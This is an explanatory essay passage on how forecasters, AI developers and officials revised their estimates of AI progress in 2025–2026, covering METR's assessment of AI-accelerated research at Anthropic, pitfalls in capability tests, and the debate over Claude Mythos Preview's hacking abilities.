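The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes its forecast revisions and the reasons for them, so its record shows how a specialized group changes its estimates. The forecasts below concern two milestones: AI that makes human programmers unnecessary and, later, AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary.

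| Date | Revision |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | A new model puts full automation of coding about 3–5 years later than the old one did |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Forecasts get slightly shorter, and the group feels more confident |
| November 2026 | All the update's authors expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027 |

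The first of these revisions moved toward later dates, so the series is not a steady climb from a low anchor. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. Early evidence seemed to support that change. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace the group's scenario predicted, an estimate later revised to 75%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved back toward earlier dates, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, barely changed them.

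METR's findings about Anthropic prompted the November revision. METR's investigators spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng, they estimated that scores on an internal version of the Epoch index had risen by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since. That is 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up.

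Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given under a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. The group had lowered its estimate of this speed-up in December. Still, well-calibrated forecasters should be this surprised about once in 25 forecasts, so one miss is weak evidence that the group updates too slowly.

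Much of the underestimate comes from a lack of information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, but including the company's unreleased models rules that out. An outside forecaster could therefore reason correctly from the public scores and still make too low an estimate.

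Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks people who made large revisions had made a mistake, because public hints already existed. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

But outsiders had reasons to discount the company's own figures. When an Anthropic survey suggested in April that a new model had made employees four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what employees had been asked and how long they had spent answering. METR (2026) concluded in May that a similar survey in an Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing. Forecasters were right to give such surveys little weight, but several weak hints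 in the same direction should still have shifted their forecasts somewhat.

The revised forecasts could also be too aggressive. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

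Other forecasters revised their forecasts in the same month. Nextgov/FCW reported that Sentinel, a forecasting group, brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists more people who reconsidered after METR's report, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. When several people revise their forecasts because of one report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

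### When a test finds nothing

A model may fail a test because it lacks the skill, or because it had a poor prompt, too few attempts or none of the tools it would have in normal use. These conditions affect how likely the test is to detect a skill the model has, so a failure under poor conditions is weak evidence that the skill is absent.

Epoch AI checked several measures of AI capability for an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models. One measure, from a coding test called WeirdML V2, showed none. The test gives models five attempts and no outside tools, and companies had not focused their recent training on working that way. The result is therefore good evidence of how models perform under those restrictions, but poor evidence of what they can do with a full set of tools.

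A test can also miss an improvement if earlier models already scored near the maximum. In spring 2026, some people argued that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because the two had similar scores. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that the scores were similar because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and many of the tests were too easy to separate the models. Harder tests then showed a large gap.

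The highest achievable score on a test can be well below 100%. OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym before the Hugging Face break-in. ExploitGym's designers estimated that only 60% to 70% of its tasks permit the kind of attack it asks for. A model that scores 60% may therefore have almost no room left to improve on the test, even though it appears to have plenty.

An AI tool can become so useful that experiments underestimate its benefit. METR (2026) had been comparing how fast software developers work with and without AI. In February, it reported that more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The developers who benefit most are probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured benefit too low. METR believed that developers had sped up since early 2025, but called its data very weak evidence of how much.

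### Claude Mythos Preview

The argument over Mythos Preview is also a reason not to assume that first judgments of a capability jump are too low. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and described a leap in its ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. The company considered the model dangerous enough to limit access to selected organizations, which were offered up to $100 million in credits for securing their software.

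Epoch AI found clear support for half of this claim. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend on a combined index of about 15 hacking tests, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of the tests involved exploiting known weaknesses. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, also describes a step up in a field that was already improving fast.

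The gain in finding weaknesses is harder to establish. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the organizations were also spending far more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a piece of software that earlier AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. A model far better at finding flaws than those tools would probably have found more, unless curl had few left.

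Someone who accepted the whole announcement would have overestimated one skill, and someone who dismissed it as marketing would have underestimated the other. Developers benefit from impressive claims because they attract customers and investors. That is a reason to give their claims a likelihood ratio closer to 1, but not to ignore a claim that outside tests support.

Even a real jump in capability may have a limited effect. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that results may depend on how well people direct these models and check their work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable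 answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

This is a strong objection to judging severity directly from a test score, since most tests have checkable answers, including most of those behind METR's estimate for Anthropic. The rise in the Remote Labor Index weakens the objection somewhat because freelance projects are closer to ordinary work. The objection is also weaker for AI research, where the developer can use a new model internally without waiting for customers or regulators to adapt.

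### Developers, forecasters and officials

Normalcy bias should be weak among people who follow AI, because they expect change. They can instead develop a habit of explaining away surprising results one at a time, as a fluke, the effect of a bigger model, or a company catching up.

Developers have the best data and see it first, so anchoring on public trends should affect them least. They are more likely to underestimate a jump because their tests miss a skill or because a high rating would have consequences. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" is progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Because this baseline is fixed, it is a good safeguard against the normalization of deviance.

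Anthropic and outside reviewers have nevertheless read the evidence differently. In early November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that the company had already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The estimate of 1.9 has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of 2, so the two sides could disagree without either being biased. But this uncertainty also means that the company's preference could decide the rating.

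Forecasters outside the companies are more likely to update slowly and, as in the disasters Turner studied, to lack decisive facts that other people hold. They can also accept a figure but underrate what it implies. Cotra argues that doubling the overall pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed, because progress also depends on computing power. On a simple model, AI would have to speed up researchers' work by four to nine times at first, and perhaps ten times by now. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. The model's assumptions are rough, but "twice as fast" sounds milder than the speedup in researchers' work that Cotra thinks it requires.

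Officials depend on other people's estimates and often hear the most dramatic one first. After the Mythos announcement, officials in several countries met with banks, and by early May the White House was considering rules for releasing new models. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes Isaac Evans, who runs a software security company, on "a really big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers". Evans called the model a real technical advance but thought the response went beyond the evidence. The meetings with banks could still have been justified, even if officials thought the harm they feared was unlikely, because meeting took little effort compared with the damage it might help prevent. Officials' first estimate may be too high when a company announces a leap, and too low when a company has an unreleased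 model they haven't heard of.
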